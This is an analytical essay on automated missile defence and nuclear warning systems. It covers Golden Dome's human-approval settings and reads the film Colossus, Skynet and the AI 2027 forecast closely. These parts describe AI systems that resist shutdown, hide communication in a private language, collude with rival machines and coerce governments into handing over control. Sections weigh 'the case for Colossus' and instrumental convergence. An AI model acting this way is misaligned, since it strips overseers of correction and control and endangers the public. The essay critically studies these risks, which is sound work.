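In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, which the Pentagon now calls Golden Dome. It is meant to combine existing radars and interceptors with new ones, including interceptors in orbit that would attack missiles in the boost phase. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the programme, told the Senate that it would both defend the homeland and maintain deterrence. That aim is closer to the Eastport panel's than to Reagan's, and imperfect software could partly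 achieve it.

Officials have said that computers will do much of the work. Lisa Porter, a former deputy head of Pentagon research, said that stopping large attacks in the time available requires a system that makes decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). The Army planned a more gradual approach, starting by defining what human operators do at each of their terminals, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025).

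At the Air and Space Forces Association's conference on 14 September 2026, Guetlein described a compromise. In peacetime, he said, people can approve every action that Golden Dome takes, which he called "100% human-in-the-loop". The system could then become steadily more automated as an attack speeds up. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, accept that no chain of command could handle thousands of tracks in the time available. They support the programme, but object that Guetlein did not explain who would decide that the threat has accelerated and which targets the system may then attack by itself. They also ask what happens if an enemy learns what makes the system more automated.

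An enemy who knew the trigger could use a feint to push the system into its automatic setting, perhaps to make it waste interceptors. He might instead stay just below the trigger and attack while officers were still approving each shot. A fixed threshold in a doomsday machine has the same weaknesses, though a mistake in missile defence would do far less harm. Guetlein's compromise also has a timing problem. A boost-phase interceptor must act in the first few minutes of an attack, when the system would still be in its peacetime setting unless a crisis had come first. The need for human approval would then make a surprise attack the hardest kind to stop.

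DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's first large tests, one of them in June 2026 at the White Sands range in New Mexico, were designed to validate the command software and the links between sensors and weapons. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said that bigger and more complex tests would follow over the next year. "We want to learn where failure is so we can build to success," he said. This is the trial and error that Parnas thought essential to reliable software. Since he wrote, ships in the Red Sea and air defence crews in Ukraine and Israel have also fought large numbers of missiles and drones, so programmers now have the experience of similar systems that he found missing, at least for the terminal phase. Nobody has yet fought a battle with interceptors in orbit, and a test range cannot reproduce an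 attack by 3,000 missiles.

Money may limit the tests more than engineering does. The government expects Golden Dome to cost $180 billion, while some independent estimates exceed $1 trillion. Twelve companies have agreements worth up to $3.2 billion to build prototypes of the space-based interceptors by 2028. In August 2026, Breaking Defense's *If funding falters, 'there's no Golden Dome,' Guetlein warns* reported that work could stop in October unless Congress found a way to keep paying for it. In late October, Gopalaswamy and Dant still cited the uncertain funding as one reason no company would develop the decision software at its own expense. They had found contracts for interceptors and launches, but none for the rules that connect a sensor to a weapon.

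Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, described a request for some of the software for those rules. The program would combine radar, satellite and intelligence data and show the result within five seconds, preferably two. It would produce alerts, each with a confidence score, and could work with an analyst in the loop, with a person on the loop, or automatically. The same program could therefore be used at every position of Guetlein's slider. Khalin described a similar arrangement in Perimeter, with one system and two modes. Removing the operator would require only a change of setting, so the safeguard would be the rule about who may change it.

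Gopalaswamy and Dant want officials to write such rules in advance and rehearse them, citing Israel's civil defence command as a model. Its sirens can sound within seconds of a radar detection, with no person involved, because officials wrote the rules beforehand and have tested them against thousands of real launches. A false siren sends people to a shelter unnecessarily, but a mistaken shot from orbit could destroy a Chinese or Russian rocket carrying a satellite. Golden Dome's rules would therefore also have to identify the launches it must not attack, and someone would have to keep that list current for every launch site in the world.

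## Two rival systems linked in Colossus: The Forbin Project

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), directed by Joseph Sargent, the American government gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons and keeps no means of taking control back, whereas Golden Dome's operators could switch it out of automatic mode if that mode went wrong. The computer, Colossus, then discovers a Soviet counterpart, and the two join forces against both governments.

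The film adapts *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by the British writer D.F. Jones, set in the 1990s. In the novel Charles Forbin, the machine's designer, warns the president against giving it absolute military power, but the president dismisses his concerns. The film's Forbin has no such doubts and vouches for the machine on television. *Colossus*, an essay on a University of Southern California website, complains that the film's scientists still escape punishment and blame. It is right about blame, but by the end of the film Forbin is a prisoner and some of his colleagues are dead.

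### How the governments lose control

The president announces that since three o'clock that morning the defence of the free world "has been the responsibility of a machine". Colossus will study intelligence, decide whether an attack is about to begin, and choose and fire the weapons. He adds that it has no emotions and cannot act without a threat. Forbin tells the audience that nobody can interfere with it. It sits inside the Rocky Mountains with its own power supply and defences. Sci-Fi Film Fiesta (2020), a blog that reproduces much of the dialogue, quotes him calling it "impenetrable". On the four-step scale, Colossus acts unstoppably from the start.

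Almost at once, Colossus reports that there is another system. The Soviet Union is about to switch on Guardian, a computer just like Colossus. The CIA had seen signs of a large defence project but did not know what it was. Colossus asks for a link to Guardian in words that sound like an order. Forbin refuses and tells it not to repeat the request. It obeys, and his staff conclude that they are still in charge.

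The president allows the link anyway, because the Americans want to learn what Guardian can do. His staff believe they can stop Colossus from sending any secrets. The two machines begin with the multiplication table, reach calculus in less than an hour, and go on to mathematics that nobody has seen before. They then settle on a language that only they understand, so the staff can no longer recognise a secret and stop it. The president and the Soviet leader agree to cut the link at the same moment.

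Both machines demand the link back, and the two leaders refuse. "Action will be taken," Colossus replies. It fires a missile at an oil complex in Siberia, and Guardian fires one at an air base in Texas. The governments hurry to restore the link. Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the Soviets reconnect too late, and the American missile destroys the oil complex and a nearby town. In their cover story, the Soviets blame a meteorite and mention up to 6,000 casualties. *Overview — Colossus* (2019), on a website about computer interfaces in films, puts the deaths in the hundreds of thousands. The lower figure comes from the film's dialogue, but the government that gives it is lying about the cause.

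People had given the machines power freely until then, but from this point they do so under threat. Forbin secretly meets Kuprin, Guardian's designer, in Rome. The machines find out, order Forbin home, and threaten to destroy Moscow unless Soviet agents kill Kuprin. The agents comply. Colossus then has Forbin watched day and night. He persuades it that he needs private nights with a mistress, and his colleague Cleo Markham plays the part so that she can carry messages to the others.

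Programmers in the resistance feed Colossus a doctored test program to overload it, but it detects the attempt and orders their execution. Meanwhile, technicians in both countries begin replacing the triggers of nuclear warheads with dummies whenever a missile comes up for servicing. The plan is expected to take three years, but then Colossus orders the governments to aim their missiles at countries it does not yet control, which gives the technicians a reason to work on every missile. The conspirators celebrate, but Colossus has already noticed the dummies. In a worldwide broadcast it offers "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death", and explodes a warhead at a missile site in each country to punish the sabotage.

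Colossus assures Forbin that he will come to love it. "Never!" he answers. The novel ends with the same word and a question mark.

### Which claims need a machine with aims of its own

The plot combines several claims that are easier to judge separately. Here, a machine has aims of its own if it pursues results its makers did not choose and tries to stop them from interfering. Some of the film's warnings also apply to much simpler equipment.

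| Claim | Does it need a machine with aims of its own? | Simpler example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can correct a system that has no off switch | No | The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* |
| A machine can meet a goal in ways its makers would reject | No | Igloo White, an American bombing operation in Laos |
| Rival machines may side with each other against their owners | Yes | None |
| Control of the weapons makes the machine's threats work | Yes, because a threat needs something to demand | None, though a machine with no aims can still fire the weapons |

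### The missing off switch

*Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a long essay on the same interfaces website, finds most of the plot believable, but not the idea that engineers would make the machine impossible to unplug. *Evil AI @ The Movies* explains this with a joke, advising evil computers to choose their funding agency with care. Colossus comes from a military programme whose designers wanted to keep the Soviets out, whereas HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), comes from a space programme, and an astronaut can shut down its higher functions.

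The reason for sealing everyone out of Colossus is serious. If an American officer could switch off the country's retaliation, so could a spy or an invading soldier, which would weaken the "always" half of Feaver's always/never dilemma. But the president could have protected an off switch with codes and a rule that crews must act together, as the Air Force did with its missiles. This would have left a small risk that an enemy might use the switch, but it would have let him correct a mistake.

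An off switch would have been enough to stop a doomsday machine, which does nothing to protect itself, but it might not have been enough to stop Colossus. When the governments switched off the link between the two machines, the machines fired at them. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that many different goals give a machine reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources, improving itself and avoiding being switched off. The last of these follows because a machine that is off cannot pursue any goal. The interfaces essay points out that Colossus improves its own reasoning and equipment and seeks control of weapons and people, and that Forbin's team has done nothing to prevent this.

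An off switch for a machine like Colossus would therefore have to work before the machine could respond, and in a way it could not block. The simplest safeguard would be to leave the missile crews in place, so that the computer could not launch missiles on its own before it was switched off.

### Preventing war

In *Part Eight*, the film magazine The Dissolve described Colossus as unable to tell the spirit of its mission from the letter. According to Strange Horizons, the mission leads to tyranny because the machine can guarantee peace only by controlling the species that makes war. If preventing war were all that mattered, the reasoning would be hard to fault. Governments start wars, so Colossus uses threats to take away their power to choose, and it kills thousands to make the threats believable, because a war would kill more. Its makers also cared about self-government and about the people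 in the Siberian town, but nothing in its behaviour suggests that they built those concerns into it.

The film leaves unclear what goal the programmers gave Colossus. The president describes a system for defending the United States and its allies, whereas Colossus says in its broadcast that it was built to prevent war. A machine devoted to defending the United States would be unlikely to explode a warhead in an American silo. Perhaps the programmers gave it a broader goal than the president announced. It may also have changed the goal as it learned, since the staff say that its computing power has grown two-hundredfold and that the section imitating human learning is not working as expected. More careful instructions would have prevented the first fault but not the second.

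*We Defend Every Place*, the opening chapter of *The Closed World* (1996) by the historian of technology Paul Edwards, describes a real system that met its goal in the wrong way. From 1967 to 1972 the US Air Force ran Operation Igloo White against the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the route through Laos by which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south. Aircraft and troops had scattered thousands of sensors, some shaped like twigs or animal droppings, that detected engine noise, body heat and the smell of urine. Computers in Thailand turned the signals into moving marks on a map, guided jets to the right square and could also release the bombs. The process took about five minutes, and usually no American saw the target.

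The Air Force claimed more than 35,000 trucks destroyed. A 1971 Senate report found that the Air Force's claims for the previous year far exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. The guerrillas had learned to set off the sensors with bags of urine and tape recordings of trucks, and the jets had bombed empty jungle.

Igloo White cost about $1 billion a year and reported excellent figures, but it did not stop the supplies. It shows that a system with no desires of its own can score well on the measure its makers chose and still fail at what they wanted. Igloo White is weaker evidence for the rest of the plot, because it only reported success it had not achieved, whereas Colossus actually prevents war and invents a method that nobody had considered.

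### Why the rivals take the same side

Weidenbaum (2020), in *Klaatu You (41)*, complains mildly that the two machines "merely become cybernetic buddies", unlike the two superintelligent computers in the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), which remain in conflict. The interfaces essay suggests that Colossus finds Guardian more interesting than people because Guardian can keep up with it. The University of Southern California essay compares the machines to the young people of the late 1960s, rebelling against their parents and settling the Cold War on their own terms. It also notes that the film opened a few months after the first connection on ARPANET, the ancestor of the internet.

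Whether the machines became allies would depend on their goals, not on how similar their circuits were. If each wanted its own country to win, they would be enemies, however well they understood each other. If both wanted only to prevent war, they would see the two governments as the obstacle. The film's claim is therefore plausible if the machines share a goal, and *Person of Interest* shows what might happen if they don't.

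The machines also need each other for a practical reason. According to the interfaces essay, Colossus can launch its missiles but cannot aim them. At the start, its missiles point at the Soviet Union and Guardian's point at the United States, so Colossus cannot easily bomb the government that controls its end of the cable, but Guardian can. Together they can coerce both governments. The University of Southern California essay says that Colossus then destroys Guardian, but in the film Colossus announces that the two have become one.

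Real warning systems on opposing sides have affected each other because each monitored the other's forces, though the systems were not connected and had no aims of their own. Reacting to a rival's alert is very different from forming an alliance with that rival.

### What gives the threats their force

The president gives Colossus both the authority to launch missiles and the physical ability to fire them. Its threats depend on the ability to fire. Once the missiles have flown, both governments would withdraw the authority, but Colossus could still fire. If officers still had to turn the keys, the president could have told them to ignore Colossus. Later in the film he says that without its weapons the computer is "just a souped-up adding machine", which is a good reason for the resistance to target the warheads.

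Schelling describes a man who threatens to blow up himself and a companion in a dispute over an open window. The threat is unconvincing because he would die too. Colossus loses nothing it values by destroying a town, so people believe its threats without any commitment device. Schelling also thought a threat must contain a promise that those who comply will be safe, and Colossus does this less well. The Soviets were trying to reconnect Guardian when the missile landed. Colossus had given them only as long as the missile took to arrive, and it punished them for being slow as if they had refused.

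The plan to fit dummy triggers was unlikely to succeed. Suppose the technicians must alter 1,000 missiles in each country, and Colossus has a one in 1,000 chance of noticing each alteration. The chance of altering all 2,000 unnoticed is 0.999^2000, or about 14 per cent. Altering only some of the missiles would have achieved little, because Colossus could still threaten several cities with even a few live warheads.

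Colossus depends on people as much as on its warheads. It cannot kill Kuprin, shoot the programmers or build itself a voice, so it threatens cities to make people do these things. If enough people had refused together, they might have weakened it. But Colossus tells the world that people will eventually defend it out of self-interest, as it cures disease and ends famine. If they did, it could rule without its missiles.

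### The case for Colossus

The interfaces essay defends the machine more than most viewers would. War has killed between 150 million and a billion people, so a machine that "thinks in numbers" might accept a million deaths to prevent another billion. People already accept harm for a later benefit, as with an injection, and they pull a toddler away from a busy road however much it cries. The essay supposes that a superintelligent machine might see mankind as an adult sees that toddler, and might know how close the danger was. It adds that no human ruler could use this argument, because none has such foresight.

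A rough calculation shows how strong the argument could be. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in each of the 21 years from 1970 to 1991, the chance of at least one war would have been about 19 per cent. If such a war killed 500 million people, the expected loss would have been about 95 million lives. By comparison, Colossus's seizure of power kills perhaps several thousand people.

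The comparison leaves out the chance that Colossus would cause a disaster. On these figures, its rule would be worse than the Cold War if it had more than a 19 per cent chance of killing 500 million people in the same period. Nobody in the film could judge that chance. Forbin's evidence that the machine is wise is mainly its mathematics, which is little guide to how it would treat a rebellion. Colossus has also promised to punish disobedience with death.

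The calculation also compares Colossus only with going on as before, although governments could reduce the risk by other means. The Cold War ended without a machine in charge. The interfaces essay credits public education, patient diplomacy and Petrov, among other things. It also faults Colossus for never explaining its forecasts or showing people the alternatives, which a superior intelligence should have been able to do.

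Colossus argues that freedom is an illusion and that submitting to a machine hurts human pride less than submitting to other people. That may be true of pride, but human dictators grow old, quarrel with their generals and die, so their subjects can hope to outlast them. Klaatu's robots in *The Day the Earth Stood Still* also enforce peace permanently, but they let each planet govern itself as long as it does not attack anyone. Colossus's claim to be preventing war cannot justify its power to order half a million people to leave Crete so that it can build a more powerful successor there, or to deal with overpopulation, as it also intends to do.

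The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the film's message as the usual one that it is better to be human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, than to surrender to machines. That position would be hard to defend if war were nearly certain. It is much easier to defend if people can still lower the risk themselves, because Colossus, unlike a mistaken policy, cannot be changed.

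### Skynet and the Entity

In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet, a defence computer built for SAC and NORAD, turns against mankind. A soldier from the future explains that it "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side", and decided on extermination in a microsecond. Colossus wants obedient subjects and will bargain with them, as it does when Forbin negotiates his private nights. People cannot bargain with Skynet because it wants nothing from them.

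In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet's operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to shut it down. It responds by firing at Russia, knowing that Russia's retaliation will kill its enemies at home. Skynet needs no ally like Guardian because it can use ordinary deterrence as a weapon against its own side. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), it has spread through so many ordinary computers that there is no central machine to destroy. Colossus is the more useful warning about badly chosen goals, because it keeps to something like its original purpose, while Skynet abandons defence altogether.

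In both stories the government hands over the weapons, but in *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), a rogue artificial intelligence called the Entity breaks into the nuclear powers' systems and takes over their arsenals one after another. As its control spreads, advisers urge the American president to destroy the other countries' weapons before the Entity can use them, but she refuses to start a nuclear war in order to prevent one.

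The Entity's method would be harder to carry out in reality than Colossus's. An intruder in the American network could not turn the keys in a Minuteman launch centre, so it would have to send the crews a convincing order with valid codes. It might do better to fake an attack and frighten the president into giving a genuine order. Past alarms have come close to the early stages of that plot without any intruder. The film's most realistic scene is therefore the argument in the president's bunker, where people press for a first strike.

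### Edwards and the closed world

Edwards uses the phrase "closed-world discourse" for the language, technologies and practices that supported the American vision of centrally controlled, automated global power. Computers made it practical to run military forces from one centre, and they encouraged officials to imagine world politics as a system that could be managed by technical means. He counts SAGE, Igloo White and Reagan's missile shield as parts of the same project.

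*Cyberpunks in Cyberspace* (Edwards, 1995) traces the term "closed world" to the critic Sherman Hawkins, who used it for plays set in a confined place, such as a castle or walled city, where the action consists of attempts to break in or get out. The typical plot is a siege. The alternative is a "green world" of forests and meadows, where the rules of the closed world no longer apply.

The idea fits *Colossus* well. Edwards calls its computer "disembodied" and "panoptic", or all-seeing. Forbin begins the film by sealing the machine inside its mountain. After he slips away to Rome to meet Kuprin, it orders him home and confines him to his own compound, under its cameras. By the end the enclosure covers the whole world, and there is no green world to flee to. Edwards finds one in *The Terminator*, whose heroine drives off towards the mountains of Mexico. Edwards's approach also explains why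 the film's president seems so calm about his decision. The president has long thought of the world as a system that the right machine could manage, and Colossus looks like the next improvement.

Edwards is less reliable on the question of who decides. He lists "any launch-on-warning nuclear defense system" among autonomous weapons, which identify their targets and decide to attack. Under the American plans, however, the president still had to give the order. Edwards is interested in how far the military tried to make people and machines work as one unit, and a hurried president may well resemble a component. But treating launch-on-warning systems as autonomous weapons hides the fact that real presidents kept the launch decision, which the film's president hands over to Colossus.

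### The bargain in *AI 2027*

AI 2027, a forecast written as a story, returned to the idea of rival machines cooperating. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent, to build artificial intelligence far more capable than people. In both of its endings, the rival powers strike a deal that involves a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended.

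In the ending where the race continues, the American and Chinese systems are both misaligned. They negotiate a treaty on behalf of their governments, which agree to let a new system called Consensus-1 enforce the peace. The two systems have secretly designed it to serve their own goals, and it eventually kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the American system obeys a committee of company leaders and officials. The Chinese one is misaligned but weaker, and the United States gives it a share of the resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation.

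Colossus and Guardian have the same goal, but the systems in *AI 2027* do not need a shared goal to make a deal. Suppose two systems are competing for resources worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20. Each can expect 40 on average from fighting, but would get 50 from sharing the resources equally without a war. Both will prefer to share, however little they have in common, provided each trusts the other to keep the deal.

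The same reasoning applies to human governments, which often fight or arm themselves because they cannot be sure that a rival will keep its word. Consensus-1 is meant to solve this problem by acting as a commitment device, since neither side can easily cheat once a jointly designed system controls the resources. The merger of Colossus and Guardian has the same effect, though the film never explains it in these terms. The forecast's weak point is whether each system could inspect the joint design well enough to trust it. If not, the two might stay in conflict, like the pair in *Person of Interest*.

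Colossus demands its link openly and uses missiles to restore it when it is cut, so the governments know within hours that they have lost control. The misaligned American and Chinese systems in *AI 2027* instead gain power mostly by winning trust through good results and good advice, and the treaty looks like a success to the people who sign it. Such systems would not need launch authority, so a rule keeping it in human hands would give little protection against them.

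AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a follow-up published early in 2026, gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only a month behind it. Consensus-1 enforces a treaty in this version too. In a comment on the project's blog, one reader accepted that misaligned systems would be under pressure to cooperate, but called it an "illusion that the Humans remain the Admins". The reader argued that ordering a dangerous system to shut down would be theatre, and that an arbiter that enforced the treaty would end human control instead of preserving it.

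The reader therefore doubts the people in the story rather than the bargain. A comment on the LessWrong version of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* makes the worry more concrete by describing how Consensus-1 would use a robotic police force against anyone who broke the treaty. Even if human officials had drafted every clause, the police would side with Consensus-1 if it opposed a change they later wanted to make. Forbin's government also wrote its machine's instructions, then found that it could not change them.

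## How real warning systems affect each other

The American and Soviet warning systems each watched the other side's forces, and officers changed the readiness of their own forces according to what they saw. A precaution on one side therefore looked like a warning to the other side. The real systems had no direct link like the cable over which Colossus and Guardian join forces in the film.

### Coupling

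Two warning systems are coupled when each reacts to what the other side does. Former Hudson Institute analyst Paul Bracken treated such coupling as a central danger in his book *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983). The New York Review of Books quotes his view that the greatest change in nuclear forces over the previous 20 years was the "shift from loose to tight coupling".

In a later essay, *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, Bracken explained the change. An army can lose a regiment and fight on, so its commanders can overlook a small threat. But a single submarine might destroy much of a bomber force or kill the national leadership. Nuclear commanders therefore try to deal with every small threat at once, from the centre, with reactions prepared beforehand.

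Carter distinguishes strategic warning, which indicates that an attack is imminent, from tactical warning, which indicates that one is already under way. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were tactical. The two sides' warning systems affect each other mainly through strategic warning, because moving bombers and putting crews on alert are signs that the other side's intelligence officers look for. Strategic warning is also harder to check, because raw radar data can show that no missiles are in flight but not that a government has no intention of launching them.

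In April 1978 two Soviet submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, where their missiles could have struck Washington or the bomber bases with very little warning. The US Navy's underwater listening network tracked them. SAC raised the alert at several bases and then dispersed its aircraft to other airfields to show the Soviets it had noticed. The Soviets apparently detected this almost immediately, and the submarines soon returned to their usual stations. Bracken uses the episode to show how closely the two forces interacted. The dispersal calmed things down in this case, but he thought the same move during a crisis might have looked like preparation for an attack.

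His model for a crisis that escalated was the summer of 1914, when one European army's mobilisation set off the next. Russia considered mobilising against Austria alone, but its planners objected that a partial mobilisation would wreck the plan for a full one. William Odom, the White House aide who had objected to the launch-under-attack option, also saw a resemblance to 1914. "You tend to do the things you are organized to do," he told a Harvard seminar in 1980.

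The parallel with 1914 is limited, because Germany's mobilisation plan led straight into an invasion of Belgium, whereas bombers on alert can return to base. Many historians also think that leaders in Berlin and Vienna knowingly accepted the risk of a general war, in which case the mobilisation timetables were only part of its cause.

### When a reply fades and when it grows

In a simple model, an alert dies down if each side answers the other's latest rise in readiness with a smaller one, and grows if each answers with a larger one. Suppose one side raises its readiness by 10 units, and every reply is a fixed multiple of the rise before it. If the multiple is 0.8, the other side answers with 8 and the first side with 6.4, and the tenth reply is about 1. If the multiple is 1.3, the first two replies are 13 and 16.9, and the ninth is about 106.

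Suppose one government orders an attack when the level reaches 100. If each reply is 1.3 times the last, the exchange reaches that level in about nine hours when replies take an hour each, and in about nine seconds when software replies within a second. The slower exchange gives people time to lower the multiple, though it also passes 100 if they don't. If both governments take fright after the third reply, at 22, and make each later reply 0.8 times the last, the next two replies are 17.6 and 14.1.

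An alarm can fade even if only one side responds cautiously. If one side raises its alert by 1.3 times the other's increase, and the other responds by 0.7 times, each full exchange multiplies the rise by 0.91. One side can therefore stop a spiral by itself, but it has to accept being less ready than its opponent for a while, which a government afraid of a first strike is least willing to do.

Additional nuclear powers make a spiral more likely. Bracken's *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (2019) considered the command systems of at least 18 countries. Suppose each of three rivals raises its alert level by 0.6 times the combined rises of the other two. Between any two of them, each rise would be smaller than the last, and an alarm would die out quickly. But if all three raise their alert levels by 10 points, each responds with a rise of 12 points and then 14.4.

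The multiple may also rise during a crisis. Bracken argued that in peacetime the checks within each command damp its reactions, and that going on alert removes them. If the multiple is 0.8 for rises below 20 and 1.3 for anything above, a shock of 10 fades away and a shock of 25 grows without limit. A long record of small shocks that faded would then be little help in predicting the effect of a large one.

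### Tight links within one side

Bracken's argument resembles one that the sociologist Charles Perrow made about industry in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Perrow argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and are so tightly linked that one failure leads to the next before anyone can understand what is happening. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

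Scott Sagan applied this to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In one of his cases, on the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun, but an officer stopped them by driving a car towards the runway with its lights flashing.

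Leitenberg (1995), surveying the first 50 years of nuclear weapons, separates accidents that one side brought on itself from encounters between the two sides' forces. The bear incident was an accident. An encounter followed two days later, when an American U-2 on an air-sampling flight near the North Pole lost its way and flew over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters, carrying nuclear missiles because of the alert, took off from Alaska to protect it. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that his forces could easily have taken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

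Unrelated events can also look like a pattern. On 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, Moscow proposed to Washington a joint military intervention at Suez. That night American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. A general at the White House reportedly feared that these might set off the NATO war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes. According to Bracken, the jets were swans, the hundred fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise.

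Bracken thought that better sensors would make such coincidences more common. Suppose each of 20 independent indicators has a 1 per cent chance of looking alarming on any given night for some harmless reason. Four or more will look alarming on the same night about once in 60 years. With 200 indicators, this will happen about one night in seven. Officers can allow for this only if they know how many harmless readings to expect, and in a crisis they have no settled normal level to compare with.

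### The alerts that did not run away

The superpowers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces several times, and none of these alerts ended in war. In October 1962 the US Strategic Air Command went to one step short of war readiness. Soviet forces also went on alert, but both governments negotiated and stood down. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly put American forces on alert. According to Sagan and Suri's *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, he wanted to show Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War. Moscow did not raise its own alert level in response, and the war went on. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States raised its alert level worldwide to discourage the Soviets from sending troops to Egypt. Soviet leaders decided not to respond with an alert.

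In the example's terms, Soviet leaders often kept their own multiple well below 1. They could do this because they had hours or days to think and judged each alert as a political message as well as a military measure. This is good evidence against the idea that alerts automatically amplify each other.

The peaceful end of the major alerts is weak evidence about how dangerous they were. If four alerts had each had a one in four chance of running out of control, there would still have been about a 32 per cent chance of all four ending peacefully. An incident may end harmlessly because the safeguards worked or only because people were lucky. Sagan called this difficulty "the catch 22 of close calls", a phrase that a Hudson Institute paper on launch decisions repeats.

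Scholars disagree about crises in the same way. Some think nuclear use is so unlikely that governments can enter a crisis with little fear of it, while others think escalation is highly plausible. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) offers a way to reconcile these views by distinguishing crises according to how much either side would gain by using nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. Bracken's fears fit crises where leaders have poor control over escalation, but they fit the October 1973 alert badly because one side chose not to react.

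### RYAN and Able Archer

In May 1981 Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and KGB head Yuri Andropov told senior KGB officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and military intelligence began a joint effort to detect the preparations. The effort became known as RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack.

Part of RYAN was a computer model. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the model to 1979 and describes it as an attempt to assess the risk of an American first strike from military, political and economic indicators. The best source on it is a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviewed American intelligence for the White House. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's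 finding that the model drew on a "database of over 40,000 weighted elements". The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. By the board's account, Soviet leaders considered a score of 60 safe and 40 dangerously weak, and by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

A score of this kind is informative, because a country that is falling behind has more to fear. But it substitutes a ratio of strengths for a judgement about the enemy's intentions. The United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union in the 1950s and did not attack. If officials took a score of 40 to mean that war was likely, an American economic boom could have moved the score towards that level.

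KGB officers abroad also gathered signs of a possible attack by hand. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, described instructions to watch for lights on late in government offices and for unusual blood drives. Many of his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming, but they reported what Moscow had asked for. Officials there read the reports as confirmation and asked for more. This feedback between KGB headquarters and its stations could continue without any action by NATO.

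In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It came six weeks after Petrov's false alarm and shortly before NATO deployed Pershing missiles in West Germany. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2013) quotes a CIA estimate that Soviet air units in Germany and Poland went on high alert, "with readying of nuclear strike forces".

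Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American alert in response. He did not know how worried the Soviets might be. According to the board's report, published in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), he acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance". The American alert was not raised, and the exercise ended a few days later. The board thought his choice fortunate, because an officer who knew about the Soviet alert and followed the usual practice might have raised the American one.

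Historians still argue about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. In 1984 the CIA concluded that they did not see a "genuine danger of imminent conflict", and its acting director, John McMahon, noted that they had used international tension to mobilise their people before. The National Security Archive published his memo along with other evidence that some Soviet leaders may have been "rattling their pots and pans" to stop the Pershing deployment. But Nate Jones argues, in an article hosted by the National Security Archive, that documents released since then show real fear in the Kremlin. The National Security Archive (2018) later added a speech from the Ukrainian KGB archive in which Andropov spoke of a real risk of war, and warnings to the Politburo about NATO's autumn exercises.

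The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Able Archer did not bring the world close to war. He found that Warsaw Pact intelligence services had followed such exercises for years, and that RYAN was still at an early stage in 1983. This is a strong objection to the idea that a computer score drove Soviet policy that November. But there is still evidence that Soviet air units prepared their nuclear weapons during a NATO exercise, which is coupling whatever the Politburo believed. Reagan called the reports of Soviet alarm "really scary" in June 1984, and they gave him another reason to seek talks with Moscow.

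In the German television series *Deutschland 83* (2015), East German intelligence makes the same mistake as the KGB. A young spy inside the West German army learns that Able Archer is only an exercise, but his superiors have already decided what they want the evidence to show.

### The crash of May 2010 and "flash war"

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share index fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. American regulators traced the fall to a mutual fund's program that sold about $4 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the market's future value. The program set its selling speed by trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster.

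This loop arose without anyone designing it, because each program's output became another's input. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the price began to recover.

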